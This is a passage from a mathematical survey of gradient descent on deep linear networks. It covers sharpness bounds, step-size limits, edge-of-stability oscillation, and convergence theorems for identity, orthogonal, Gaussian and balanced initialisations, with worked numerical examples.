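This sum is the curvature along uvᵀ under the map Z ↦ Σ_i P_iP_iᵀZQ_iᵀQ_i, so the sharpness is at least this large. For each i from 1 to L − 1, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives p_i q_{i+1} ≥ uᵀΦv = ‖Φ‖. Since p_0 and q_{L+1} are both 1, the product of the L terms in the sum is at least ‖Φ‖^(2L−2). By the AM-GM inequality, the sum is then at least L·‖Φ‖^(2−2/L). Balanced layers attain this bound.

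The step size must therefore be at most 2/(L·‖Φ‖^(2−2/L)). Nar and Sastry also turn this around. If gradient descent from a random start has converged with step size η, then almost surely

‖W‖ ≤ (2/(Lη))^(L/(2L−2)).

If training converges at a given step size, that step size thus limits how far the learned map can stretch any input. The table gives the largest stable step size for a target of spectral norm 3 and the largest spectral norm a network can learn at η = 0.1.

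| Depth L | Least sharpness for ‖Φ‖ = 3 | Ceiling on η for ‖Φ‖ = 3 | Largest ‖W‖ at η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 | 10 |
| 3 | 13.0 | 0.154 | 4.15 |
| 4 | 20.8 | 0.096 | 2.92 |
| 10 | 72.2 | 0.028 | 1.47 |
| 20 | 161 | 0.012 | 1 |

The largest stable step size is 2 for a one-layer network, whatever the target, but depends on the target when there are more layers. For example, a 20-layer network trained with step size η = 0.1 cannot learn any map that stretches some vector.

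Extra depth can raise the largest stable step size when ‖Φ‖ is below 1. In that case, the least sharpness falls with depth until L reaches 2 ln(1/‖Φ‖), then rises. For ‖Φ‖ = 0.1, it is 0.2 with two layers, about 0.126 with four or five, and higher again with six.

Depth also affects how fast training converges at step sizes below the largest stable one. *Depth, Not Data* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies balanced layers on whitened data when the non-zero singular values of Φ are all 1. If Φ does not have full rank, the Hessian at the minimum has only two distinct non-zero eigenvalues, L and 1. The eigenvalue is L in directions where every layer contributes to the change in W, and 1 in directions where only the first or the last layer does. In the paper's experiments on networks with two to seven layers, the ratio between the two groups of eigenvalues was close to L. At η = 1/L, one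 update removes an error in the directions with eigenvalue L but multiplies an error in the directions with eigenvalue 1 by 1 − 1/L. Rank-deficient targets therefore take longer to fit as depth grows, even when the data are whitened.

### Flattest minima need not be balanced

With two layers, a minimum is flattest exactly when ‖W_1‖ and ‖W_2‖ both equal √‖Φ‖. Balance requires more, because then all the singular values of the layers must agree. Kamber and Parhi illustrate the difference with Φ = diag(11, 2, 1), the diagonal matrix with these entries, and the factors

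W_2 = diag(√11, ⅔, 1), W_1 = diag(√11, 3, 1).

Both layers have spectral norm √11 ≈ 3.32, so the sharpness is 11 + 11 = 22, the least possible. (Without the factor ½ in the loss, it would be 44.) But the layers are not balanced, because their squared Frobenius norms differ (about 12.4 and 21). The sharpness would be the same if the middle entries were any two numbers with product 2, as long as neither exceeded √11 in size. In general, how a smaller singular value is split between the layers does not affect the sharpness if it stays below the top one in both.

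The answer changes if flatness means a small trace of the Hessian, the sum of all its eigenvalues. At a minimum of a two-layer network with d inputs and d outputs, the trace is d(‖W_1‖_F² + ‖W_2‖_F²), which is smallest exactly at the balanced minima. In the example, the trace is about 100 for the factors above and 84 for the balanced factors, both diag(√11, √2, 1). Ding and co-authors (2024) showed that flat and balanced minima coincide at depth two, using a version of the trace rescaled to allow for unequal numbers of inputs and outputs. Their theorem is compatible with the counterexample because the two use different measures of flatness. The top eigenvalue determines the stability of gradient descent, and both minima in the example become unstable at the same step size, 2/22 ≈ 0.09.

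In networks of three or more layers, even the layers' spectral norms can differ at a flattest minimum. An example that Kamber and Parhi credit to the language model Claude Fable 5 has the target diag(1, 0.1) and the layers W_3 = diag(1, ½), W_2 = diag(1, 2/11) and W_1 = diag(1, 1.1). The sharpness is 3, the smallest possible for this target, although the first layer has norm 1.1 and the others have norm 1. The first layer stretches the second coordinate, but the later layers shrink it so much that its curvature stays below 3.

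Mulayoff and Michaeli prove that when the top singular vector v of the target Φ passes through a network at one of the flattest minima, every layer stretches it by the same factor, ‖Φ‖^(1/L). The first k layers can stretch other vectors more, but at most √L times as much as they stretch v. In the three-layer example, v is the first coordinate vector, and every layer leaves its length unchanged.

Mulayoff and Michaeli also warn against the common practice of comparing minima by plotting the loss along the straight line between them. For two weights with product 1, the minima (1, 1) and (2, ½) have sharpness 2 and 4.25, but the curvature along the line through them is 0.2 at both. The difference does not appear in the plot because the line does not follow the direction of greatest curvature at either minimum.

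### Testing the ceiling

The ceiling assumes whitened data. Marion and Chizat (2024), in *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima*, remove this assumption for networks with a single output. Let w be the vector of coefficients that the network should learn, a the mean squared size of the inputs along the direction of w, and Λ the largest eigenvalue of the data covariance. For the half-squared loss, their theorem places the least sharpness between

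L·a·‖w‖^(2−2/L) and ‖w‖^(2−2/L)·√((2L−1)Λ² + (L−1)²a²).

For whitened data, a = Λ = 1 and both bounds equal L·‖w‖^(2−2/L). For other data, the bounds can be far apart in shallow networks. For example, if ‖w‖ = 1, a = 1 and Λ = 10, the bounds are 2 and about 17 with two layers, but 1,000 and about 1,094 with a thousand layers.

Marion and Chizat then trained networks of several depths at many learning rates and measured how far each ended from the best linear fit. At every depth, training succeeded below a critical rate and failed above it. The critical rate matched the prediction from the lower bound, 2/(L·a·‖w‖^(2−2/L)), and did not depend on the scale of the initial weights. Some successful runs started with a sharpness far above 2/η.

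The initial scale affected which minimum these runs reached. From small weights, the final sharpness was close to its minimum value and did not depend on the learning rate. From larger weights, it was higher and levelled off at 2/η. With the same moderately large initial scale, a run at η = 0.04 (in the units of the half-squared loss) converged without reaching the edge of stability, while a run at η = 0.2 reached it.

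Kamber and Parhi tested the limit at individual minima. They multiplied three random Gaussian matrices to obtain a 10×20 target, which made the three matrices a minimum whose sharpness they could compute exactly. They started gradient descent within 10⁻¹² of this minimum, along the steepest direction. Gradient descent converged when η was at most 2/sharpness. When η was larger, it moved away and the loss rose sharply, but it then converged to another minimum unless η was very large. Two-layer matrix networks and scalar networks with four and 20 layers behaved the same way.

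Starting so close to the minimum makes this test precise but slow. With η five per cent above the limit, each update multiplies the displacement by −1.1, so it takes about 290 updates to grow from 10⁻¹² to 1.

In *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026) tested the two-layer formula on images. They took 5,000 examples each from MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (photographs), whitened the inputs and trained linear networks with 256 hidden units. On all three datasets, ‖W_1‖² + ‖W_2‖² approached the measured sharpness as training progressed. An alternative formula from *Cracking the Hessian* (2026), which uses only the larger of the two squares, fitted less well. At a flattest minimum the squares are equal, so the alternative formula would give half the true sharpness and allow a step size twice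 the true maximum.

In classification with whitened inputs and labels that have a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, the squared spectral norm ‖Φ‖² is at most the share of examples in the largest class. The least sharpness of a four-layer network is therefore at most about 0.71 with ten equal classes, and at most about 2.4 if half the examples belong to one class. Singh and colleagues trained four-layer networks on datasets with more and less even classes and found that the final sharpness rose with the largest share, as predicted. The trend also held with ordinary unbalanced starting weights and, roughly, with a nonlinear tanh activation. It disappeared on raw, unwhitened images, where sharpness had no consistent relationship with the class shares, so whitening is the assumption that matters most in applying these formulas to real data.

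### At the edge of stability and above the ceiling

A deep linear network that starts from small, balanced weights may never reach the edge of stability. Its sharpness rises during training, but only to about L·‖Φ‖^(2−2/L), and if this is below 2/η, the run converges. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this may help explain why nonlinear networks often don't reach the edge on simple tasks. In its experiments, a two-layer nonlinear network trained on 100 or 200 CIFAR-10 images stayed below 2/η, while one trained on more than 1,000 reached it. The comparison is only an analogy, because no single target matrix describes the nonlinear task.

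If the initial weights are large or unbalanced, a run can reach the edge of stability even when η is below the largest stable step size. It then oscillates for a while and can converge once it reaches a minimum that is flat enough. Above the largest stable step size, no minimum is flat enough, but the run does not necessarily diverge.

Suppose the layers are balanced and their singular vectors line up with those of Φ. Each singular value σ of the target then has its own one-variable problem. If s is the corresponding singular value of every layer, one update changes it to

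s − ηs^(L−1)(s^L − σ).

Near the solution s = σ^(1/L), each gradient descent step multiplies a small error by 1 − ηLσ^(2−2/L). The solution becomes unstable when η exceeds 2/(Lσ^(2−2/L)), a threshold that is lowest for the largest singular value. Ghosh and colleagues prove that just above this threshold, the largest singular value alternates between two values, one on each side of σ, while singular values with thresholds above η converge.

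They tested this with three layers and a 50×50 target whose non-zero singular values were 10, 9.5 and 9. The three step-size thresholds are about 0.0309, 0.0331 and 0.0356. As η passed each threshold, another singular value began to oscillate permanently. At η = 0.032, for example, the update above makes the top singular value of the product alternate between about 8.4 and 11.3, while the other two converge to 9.5 and 9. The second singular value oscillated for a time before it settled. As the step size increases further, the oscillation repeats every four updates, then every eight, and then becomes chaotic.

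Permanent oscillation also balances the layers. Ghosh and colleagues start one layer at zero and the others at a small multiple of the identity. For step sizes between the threshold and √2 times the threshold, they prove that the differences between the layers' squared singular values never grow, and that each update shrinks them by a definite factor while the product is below its target. Since an oscillating run keeps returning below the target, the differences tend to zero. Lowering the step size afterwards would let the run settle at a nearly balanced minimum, and they recommend this schedule for finding flat minima.

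Kamber and Parhi correct two statements by Ghosh and colleagues. The first is that flattest and balanced minima are the same. Every balanced minimum is flattest, so the claim that oscillation leads towards flattest minima still holds, but the diag(11, 2, 1) example shows that a flattest minimum need not be balanced. The second is that the layers' singular vectors can stop moving only if they align with one another and with those of Φ. Kamber and Parhi give a 2×2 counterexample, suggested by GPT-6 Astra, in which one update leaves every singular vector unchanged although the layers are not aligned. Aligned starts do stay aligned, which is all the theorems about oscillation need, but those theorems do not apply to unaligned starts.

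### Random batches and the choice of minimum

The updates so far have used the whole dataset, whereas stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch. Many researchers have argued that this randomness favours flat minima. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) solves a deep linear model in which SGD has no inherent bias towards flat minima. The labels are y = Vx + ε, where V is a fixed matrix and ε is noise that the network cannot predict. Earlier work had shown that, for small η, SGD approximately minimises the loss plus η/4 times the mean squared length of the batch gradient. Among the global minima, it therefore tends towards those where the gradient varies least between batches.

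The noise determines whether these minima are also the flattest. Each output contributes to the trace of the Hessian according to how strongly it responds to the weights. Its contribution to the gradient fluctuation is the same, multiplied by the variance of its noise. If the outputs have uncorrelated noise of equal variance, the trace and the fluctuation are proportional, and SGD tends towards the minima with the smallest trace. If some outputs are noisier, SGD makes those outputs less sensitive to the weights, even when this makes the others more sensitive and raises the trace.

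Suppose V is the 2×2 identity matrix, the inputs are whitened, and the noise in one output has a standard deviation σ times that in the other. For a very deep network, the paper's formula gives a trace of about (σ + 2 + 1/σ)/4 times the minimum. When σ = 10, the trace is about 3 times the minimum, and the largest eigenvalue rises from L to about 10L. In an experiment by Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, SGD steadily increased the sharpness of a linear network with uneven noise until they switched to the full dataset. Nonlinear networks, including transformers, also ended at sharper solutions when the label noise was more uneven.

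This model describes which minimum SGD reaches at small step sizes, and it does not explain the edge of stability. It also does not change the largest stable step size, because the average SGD update near a minimum is the full gradient step. In the example, that limit is 2/L, but the minimum that SGD tends to reach when σ = 10 is stable only up to about 0.2/L. For step sizes between these values, SGD cannot settle at that minimum, and which flatter one it would reach instead is an open question.

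## Starting with every layer near the identity

The smoothness constant K gives a safe step size only while the layers' spectral norms stay below a known bound. One way to keep them there is to start every layer at the identity matrix, as in a linear residual network. Each layer of such a network adds a linear correction U_i to its input, so W_i = I + U_i, and setting every U_i to zero makes every layer the identity. Layers are d × d unless stated otherwise.

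### Singular values near 1

At the start, every product of consecutive layers is the identity, so all its singular values are 1. Suppose each layer stays within a spectral distance a/L of the identity during training, for some constant a. Its singular values then lie between 1 − a/L and 1 + a/L, and those of any product of at most L layers lie between (1 − a/L)^L and (1 + a/L)^L. For deep networks these bounds are close to e^(−a) and e^a, so they hardly depend on depth.

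The upper limit bounds the curvature. Setting B = 1 + a/L in the formula for K gives

K = L(1 + a/L)^(2L−2) + (L−1)(1 + a/L)^(L−2)‖W − Φ‖.

The lower limit keeps the gradient large. The gradient for layer i is the error W − Φ multiplied on each side by the transpose of a partial product, so its Frobenius norm is at least (1 − a/L)^(L−1)‖W − Φ‖_F. Squaring this and adding up the L layers gives the PL condition with

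μ = L(1 − a/L)^(2L−2).

K and μ both grow in proportion to L, so their ratio, which determines the number of updates, changes little. With a = ½ and an error ‖W − Φ‖ of at most ½, K/μ is about 7.7 for ten layers and 9.4 for a hundred. Going from ten layers to a hundred shrinks the step size 1/K by a factor of about 11, but each step also reduces the error through ten times as many layers.

Bartlett, Helmbold and Long (2018), in *Gradient descent with identity initialization efficiently learns positive definite linear transformations*, show that the layers stay close to the identity by adding up the updates. Each update moves a layer by at most a constant times η‖W − Φ‖_F and multiplies the error by roughly 1 − cηL, where c is a constant. Summing the geometric series shows that no layer moves farther than a constant times ‖I − Φ‖_F/L. If the initial loss is below a fixed constant, this distance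 is within the allowed a/L, and gradient descent converges exponentially fast.

The constant in their proof is below 0.001, so Φ must be within 0.05 of the identity in Frobenius norm. Their step size is also very small, because they bound the Hessian's Frobenius norm instead of its spectral norm, which adds a factor of d⁵ to the smoothness constant.

### Positive semidefinite targets

Much more distant targets are within reach if Φ is symmetric and positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. For these targets, Nar and Sastry prove that gradient descent from identity layers converges whenever

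η ≤ min{ 1/L , 1/(L·‖Φ‖^(2−2/L)) },

and that every layer converges to the same matrix, Φ^(1/L). The layers are then balanced, so the solution is one of the flattest minima.

The proof reduces the matrix problem to scalars. Each update builds the new layers from I and Φ by addition and multiplication, so all the layers stay equal and share the eigenvectors of Φ. Each eigenvalue w of the layers therefore follows the same one-variable update as a singular value of balanced, aligned layers, w − ηw^(L−1)(w^L − λ), where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue of Φ. For positive λ, each update multiplies the distance from w to λ^(1/L) by

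1 − ηw^(L−1)(w^(L−1) + w^(L−2)λ^(1/L) + … + λ^((L−1)/L)).

If this factor stays between 0 and some constant below 1, w approaches its limit from one side at an exponential rate. The factor decreases as w grows, so it only needs checking at the starting point, w = 1, and at the limit, w = λ^(1/L).

For two layers and Φ = diag(4, ¼), the theorem allows η up to 1/8. At η = 1/8, the diagonal entries of each layer change as follows.

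| Updates | First entry (limit 2) | Second entry (limit ½) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.375 | 0.906 |
| 2 | 1.738 | 0.842 |
| 4 | 1.998 | 0.756 |
| 10 | 2.000 | 0.632 |
| 40 | 2.000 | 0.515 |

When the entries are near their limits, each update multiplies the second entry's error by about 0.94 and nearly eliminates the first entry's error. The largest eigenvalue restricts the step size, and the smallest then determines how long training takes.

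Whatever the starting point, the upper limit on the step size is 2/(L·‖Φ‖^(2−2/L)), which is ¼ in this example. The theorem's limit is exactly half that whenever ‖Φ‖ is at least 1, because the theorem also rules out overshooting. At η = 0.2, which is above the theorem's limit, the first entry overshoots, going from 1 to 1.6, 2.06 and 1.96, but still converges to 2.

Nar and Sastry conclude that starting at the identity allows the largest step size, but this is not true for targets with a small norm. For Φ = 0.1·I and four layers, the flattest minimum is stable for step sizes up to about 15.8, while the theorem allows only 0.25. At η = 15, the first update takes every eigenvalue of the layers from 1 to −12.5, and the run diverges because the curvature at the identity is much higher than at the flattest minimum.

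Nar and Sastry state an exponential rate for all positive semidefinite targets, but their proof gives one only for positive eigenvalues. With two layers and λ = 0, each update replaces w with w − ηw³. After a large number t of updates, the product w² is about 1/(2ηt), which decays more slowly than any exponential.

Bartlett and colleagues independently proved a similar convergence theorem for symmetric targets whose eigenvalues are all positive. The number of layers must be at least a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of ‖Φ‖ to the smallest eigenvalue, and the step size must be at most 1/(L(1 + ‖Φ‖²)). For diag(4, ¼) and two layers, this step size limit is about 0.03, a quarter of Nar and Sastry's.

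### Targets with a negative eigenvalue

The example matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) is symmetric, with eigenvalues 3 and −1. When two layers start at the identity, both have the same eigenvalue w in the direction where the target's eigenvalue is −1. Each update multiplies w by 1 − η(w² + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for small η, so w stays positive and shrinks towards zero. Each layer's other eigenvalue converges to √3. The end-to-end matrix therefore converges to the matrix whose entries are all 1.5, and the loss converges to ½ at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero.

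Nar and Sastry prove that this happens for every symmetric Φ with a negative eigenvalue. If η satisfies the earlier limit and is also at most 1/(1 − λ_min), where λ_min is the most negative eigenvalue, the end-to-end matrix converges to the positive semidefinite matrix closest to Φ in Frobenius norm. This matrix is Φ with its negative eigenvalues replaced by zero and its eigenvectors unchanged.

With an even number of layers, no choice of step sizes lets gradient descent fit a Φ that has a negative eigenvalue −λ. All the layers remain the same symmetric matrix, and an even power of a symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Bartlett and colleagues conclude that the loss can never fall below λ²/2. With an odd number of layers, a large step can make an eigenvalue of each layer, and therefore of their product, negative. For three scalar weights and a target of −1, a step size of 0.6 takes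 the weights from 1 to −0.2, and they then converge to −1.

Keeping the layers close to the identity does not help either. Bartlett and colleagues consider penalising Σ‖W_i − I‖_F² and projecting each layer back to within a fixed spectral distance of the identity after every update. Both methods preserve the symmetry, so the lower bound on the loss still holds for even L. With projection, the bound also holds for odd L if the allowed distance is at most 1.

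Some of these targets do have good solutions near the identity. Hardt and Ma showed in 2017 that products of near-identity layers can approximate any matrix with a positive determinant and a bounded ratio of largest to smallest singular value. The 2×2 target −I, for example, is a rotation by 180°, which L layers can compute by each rotating by 180°/L. Gradient descent from the identity doesn't find this solution. Clockwise and anticlockwise rotations are equivalent from that starting point, so the layers remain symmetric matrices and never begin to rotate.

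A target with a negative determinant poses a more basic obstacle. If a layer differs from the identity by less than 1 in spectral norm, its determinant is positive, and so is the determinant of any product of such layers. The example matrix has determinant −3, so no network with such layers can fit it. *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (2026) describes the same restriction in the limit of infinite depth, where a linear residual network becomes a differential equation whose solution map always has a positive determinant. When the target's determinant is negative, training may approach a singular map while the corrections grow without bound.

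### Changing the algorithm or the end layers

Bartlett and colleagues modify gradient descent to handle targets that are not symmetric but satisfy uᵀΦu > γ for every unit vector u and some γ > 0. These include rotations by less than 90°. Each layer starts at γ^(1/L)·I, and every gradient step is followed by two corrections. The algorithm projects the end-to-end matrix onto the set of matrices with uᵀWu ≥ γ, then factors the result again so that the layers share the rotation and stretching equally. The projection keeps the singular values of the product at or above γ, and the new factorisation gives all the layers the same singular values. Together these provide the bounds needed for K and μ, and the loss converges exponentially fast. The method does not help with symmetric targets that have a negative eigenvalue, because they violate the condition on Φ. It also requires computing matrix roots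 at every step, and the paper presents it as a theoretical stand-in for penalties that encourage positivity and balance.

Wu, Wang and Ma (2019), in *Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Residual Networks*, instead change only the last layer, which they start at zero. Gradient flow then converges for every square target. The proof uses the conserved differences between neighbouring layers. All the differences start at zero except the last, which gives

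W_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀ = I + W_LᵀW_L

throughout training. If Q is the product of the first L − 1 layers, it follows that QQᵀ = (I + W_LᵀW_L)^(L−1), so no singular value of Q can fall below 1. The gradient for the last layer, (W − Φ)Qᵀ, is therefore at least as large as the error. This alone gives the PL condition with μ = 1, and the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−2t). The last layer can also acquire a negative determinant, since it starts at zero.

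Their guarantee for finite steps is much weaker. It requires a step size of order 1/L³. For two layers and the example matrix, this is at most about 5×10⁻⁷, compared with a ceiling of ⅓. In experiments with tuned step sizes, the number of updates grew roughly in proportion to L for random targets and to √L for −I, while the theorem allows growth of order L³.

Extra width can also remove the obstacle, but only if the input and output layers use it. Zou, Long and Gu (*On the Global Convergence of Training Deep Linear ResNets*, 2020) place identity layers of width m between a fixed input matrix A and a fixed output matrix B. They trained ten such layers on ten-dimensional data with the target −x plus a little noise. When A copied the input into the first ten hidden units and B read the output from the same units, training got stuck at widths of both 40 and 200. The other units stayed at zero,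 so the effective width was still ten.

Training succeeded when A fed the input into one set of hidden units and B took the output from a different set. For d inputs and k outputs, Zou and colleagues prove that d + k hidden units are enough for this arrangement at any depth, provided the entries of B are large enough. Training also succeeded with random Gaussian matrices A and B, and the width the theorem requires for them does not depend on depth.

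### Random perturbations of the identity

Adding noise to the identity layers breaks the symmetry, but training is still extremely slow if the noise is too small. In *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Shamir (2018) studies L scalar weights that start close to 1, with a negative target. The weights first shrink together, and their product becomes exponentially small in L. Each weight's gradient contains the product of the other weights, so the gradients become exponentially small too. Eventually one weight turns negative and training converges, but Shamir proves that this takes a number of updates exponential in L.

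Matrices can avoid this bottleneck because the end-to-end matrix can go around zero instead of through it. Shamir tested networks of two to eight 25×25 layers with the target −I, using 50 runs per setting. The number of updates did not grow exponentially with depth when the noise in each entry had variance 1/(Ld), but it appeared to when the variance was 1/(Ld)².

Marion and Chizat prove convergence at the larger of these scales. Their layers start at

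W_i = I + (s/√(Ld))N_i,

where the entries of N_i are independent standard Gaussians and s is a constant. The factor 1/√d keeps the spectral norm of N_i/√d at about 2, whatever the width. The factor 1/√L reflects how independent errors add up. Each layer is at a spectral distance of about 2s/√L from the identity, so a bound that multiplies the layers' norms would allow the product to grow like e^(2s√L). But random perturbations partly cancel, as the steps of a random walk do. Marion and Chizat prove that, with high probability, the singular values of every product of the first k layers stay between two positive constants that do not depend on depth.

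Their main theorem concerns gradient flow in a network with a single output, pᵀW_L…W_1x, where p is a fixed vector. Let Λ and λ₀ be the largest and smallest non-zero eigenvalues of the data covariance. If the network is deep and wide enough and the initial excess loss is at most

C·λ₀²‖p‖²/Λ,

then, with high probability, training converges to a global minimum. The constant C depends only on s. With whitened data and no noise, the condition says that the distance from p to the best coefficient vector is at most a fixed fraction of ‖p‖. The network must therefore start with a fairly good fit, as in the first theorem of Bartlett and colleagues. Shamir's target −I is much farther away, and his experiment suggests that convergence extends well beyond what the theorem covers.

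Training moves each layer by at most a constant divided by L, in Frobenius norm. The initial noise in a layer has a Frobenius norm of about s√(d/L), so in deep or wide networks most of it remains after training. If the covariance has full rank, the small movement also limits the sharpness of the final minimum to at most a constant times Λ/λ₀ times the smallest possible value. The constant depends on s but not on width or depth, so for whitened data the solution is within a constant factor of the flattest.

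*Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) tracks the path of training instead of proving that it converges. It derives mean-field equations, which describe the behaviour of a typical hidden unit, for residual layers of the form I + (β/√N)W, where N is the width. Setting β = s/√L gives the scale that Marion and Chizat use.

### Orthogonal and Gaussian starts

Every orthogonal matrix, including the identity, has all its singular values equal to 1, and so does any product of orthogonal matrices. *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks* (Hu, Xiao and Pennington, 2020) starts each layer at a random orthogonal matrix multiplied by √m, where m is the hidden width, and divides the network's output by a constant to keep its initial size reasonable. For whitened data with d_x inputs and d_y outputs and a target of bounded norm,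 the paper proves exponential convergence when m is at least of order d_x·d_y, up to logarithmic factors, a width that does not depend on depth.

Du and Hu (2019), in *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, had proved convergence from independent Gaussian weights at a width of order L·d_x·d_y. With a step size proportional to 1/L, both starts need about as many updates as ordinary linear regression, but they differ in the width they require.

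Gaussian layers need extra width because they do not stretch all vectors equally. A layer of width m, scaled to preserve squared length on average, multiplies length by at most 1 − 0.1/m on average. Over 700 layers of width 10, the average length falls by a factor of more than 1,000. Hu and colleagues prove that if the width grows more slowly than L^(1−γ), where L is the depth and γ > 0, the loss stays close to its initial value for a number of updates exponential in L^γ. The linear dependence of width on depth in Du and Hu's theorem is therefore nearly unavoidable.

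Hu and colleagues tested Gaussian and orthogonal starting weights on networks with widths from 10 to 1,000 and depths from 1 to 700. The width needed for training to succeed grew in proportion to depth with Gaussian weights but was roughly constant with orthogonal ones.

Orthogonal initialisation alone does not guarantee convergence, since the identity start is orthogonal and fails when the target is −I. The proof by Hu and colleagues also requires wide layers. Each layer moves by an amount proportional to 1/L, while its singular values start at √m. If the width m is large enough, the singular values of every partial product stay within 10 per cent of their starting values, which bounds both the curvature and the PL constant.

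The layers therefore keep larger norms than the final map requires. For whitened data and ‖Φ‖ = 1, the sharpness at the end of training is about L/d_y. The formula for the flattest minimum, applied to the rescaled network, gives a sharpness smaller by a factor of (m/d_y)^(1−1/L). With ten layers, ten outputs and 1,000 hidden units, the factor is about 63. A wide network with orthogonal initialisation can converge quickly and still end at a minimum much sharper than the flattest one.

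## Starting from small or balanced layers

Starting each layer at the identity keeps every singular value near 1, but the proofs work only for targets close to the identity or with no negative eigenvalues. Balance controls the layers' spectral norms more generally, because each layer in a balanced network has norm ‖W‖^(1/L), where W is the end-to-end matrix and L is the number of layers. As long as W stays bounded and away from matrices of lower rank, the layers are neither too large nor too close to zero. Small random weights are nearly balanced, but in a deep network they can take an extremely long time to grow.

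### Approximate balance and the deficiency margin

The convergence theorem of Arora and colleagues puts two conditions on the starting weights. The layers must be δ-balanced, meaning that ‖W_{i+1}ᵀW_{i+1} − W_iW_iᵀ‖_F is at most δ for every i. The end-to-end matrix must also have a deficiency margin c > 0, which means that

‖W − Φ‖_F ≤ σ_min(Φ) − c,

where σ_min is the smallest singular value. The rank-deficient matrix nearest to Φ is at distance σ_min(Φ), so W must start closer to Φ than any rank-deficient matrix is, with c to spare. The theorem sets

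δ = c² / (256·L³·‖Φ‖_F^(2−2/L))

and allows any step size up to

η = c^(4−2/L) / (6144·L³·‖Φ‖_F^(6−4/L)).

Gradient descent then brings the loss from ℓ₀ to ε or less within ln(ℓ₀/ε)/(η·c^(2−2/L)) updates.

The margin is a strong requirement. The example matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) has σ_min = 1, so W must start within distance 1 of it. The identity and the zero matrix are both too far away, at distances 2.83 and 3.16. Whenever Φ has full rank and at least two inputs and two outputs, ‖Φ‖_F is larger than σ_min(Φ), so the theorem excludes all starts near zero. With a single output, Φ is a row vector and both quantities equal its length. A small start then has a margin if W points at least slightly towards Φ, which happens for about half of all small random starts. If the layers start at the identity, a Φ within 0.5 of the identity is enough, which is roughly ten times the distance that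 Bartlett and colleagues allowed.

Arora and colleagues show that the theorem needs both conditions. For networks of even depth and any fixed step size, they construct unbalanced starts that have a margin but whose loss never falls below a positive constant. They also adapt the earlier example of identity layers and a target with a negative eigenvalue to construct balanced starts without a margin that fail at every step size. But some starts without a margin succeed, since identity layers converge to any positive semidefinite target, however distant.

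### From the two conditions to a convergence rate

If the loss never rises, W never gets farther from Φ than it was at the start. Its smallest singular value is therefore always at least σ_min(Φ) − ‖W − Φ‖_F, which is at least c. The same limit on the distance gives ‖W‖ ≤ 2‖Φ‖_F. Exactly balanced layers would then have spectral norms of at most (2‖Φ‖_F)^(1/L), and Arora and colleagues prove a bound of (4‖Φ‖_F)^(1/L) for approximately balanced layers.

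The margin also keeps the gradient large. To first order, one update changes W by −η times the map Z ↦ Σ_i P_iP_iᵀZQ_iᵀQ_i, applied to the error W − Φ. The same map determines the sharpness of a minimum. For balanced layers it becomes

Z ↦ Σ_i (WWᵀ)^((L−i)/L) Z (WᵀW)^((i−1)/L),

and its smallest eigenvalue is at least σ_min(W)^(2−2/L). This gives the PL condition with μ = c^(2−2/L). Small steps would multiply the loss by about 1 − 2ημ or less. The theorem promises only 1 − ημ and uses the other half to absorb the effects of imbalance and finite steps.

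Finite steps also disturb the balance. Each update can increase the imbalance by an amount proportional to η²‖W − Φ‖_F², but it also lowers the loss by at least an amount proportional to η‖W − Φ‖_F². Since the total decrease cannot exceed the initial loss, the squared errors add up to at most a constant divided by η, and the total drift from balance is at most a constant times η. A small enough η therefore keeps the layers 2δ-balanced throughout. The proof is an induction in which near-balance keeps the layers bounded, bounded layers make the loss fall, and the falling loss limits the drift from balance.

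### A guaranteed step a million times below the ceiling

For a three-layer network with one output, a target of norm 1 and a margin of c = 0.5, the theorem requires the layers to be balanced to within 3.6×10⁻⁵ and guarantees convergence for step sizes up to about 6×10⁻⁷. At that step size, it guarantees that the loss falls by a factor of a million within 58 million updates. The flattest minima have sharpness 3, so the ceiling on the step size is 2/3, about a million times larger than the theorem allows. From the balanced start with W = Φ/2, which has a margin of exactly 0.5, gradient descent with η = ⅓ achieves the same reduction in loss in four updates.

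The size of the layers explains very little of the gap. In this example ‖W‖ is at most 1.5, so exactly balanced layers have norms of at most 1.145. For layers of that size, the smoothness constant K is about 6.3, which gives a safe step size of about 0.32, half the ceiling. The rest of the gap comes from three places in the proof.

- **The worst cases do not occur together.** An update lowers the loss by about η times the squared gradient, minus a second-order term. Depending on W and the direction of the error, the squared gradient is between about 0.4 and 5 times the squared error. The second-order term can be large only if the gradient is large too, but the proof compares the largest possible second-order term with the smallest possible gradient.
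- **The constants are generous.** The proof splits the unwanted terms into several parts and allows most of them only 1/24 of the guaranteed decrease. It also replaces the eighth power of the bound on the layers' norms, which is about 40 here, with 256. After these two losses, the step size that ensures a falling loss is 7.2×10⁻⁶.
- **Balance must hold very precisely.** Keeping the drift below δ costs a further factor of L‖Φ‖_F²/c², which is 12 in this example.

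Smaller margins make the guarantee much weaker. With three layers, the bound on the number of updates grows as c^(−14/3), so it is 85 million times larger for a margin of 0.01 than for a margin of 0.5. Random starts usually have small margins, because a random direction in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the target. For a single output and d inputs, Arora and colleagues prove convergence with constant probability from random balanced layers whose margin is of order ‖Φ‖/d. Since the margin grows as W approaches Φ, they apply the theorem twice, first with the small initial margin and again once the margin has reached a constant fraction of ‖Φ‖.

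### Tolerating more imbalance

Most of the lost factor is recoverable. Nguegnang, Rauhut and Terstiege (2021), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*, measure imbalance in the spectral norm and show that a moderate amount does little harm. If neighbouring layers are within δ of balance, then

‖W_i‖² ≤ ‖W‖^(2/L) + (L+1)²δ

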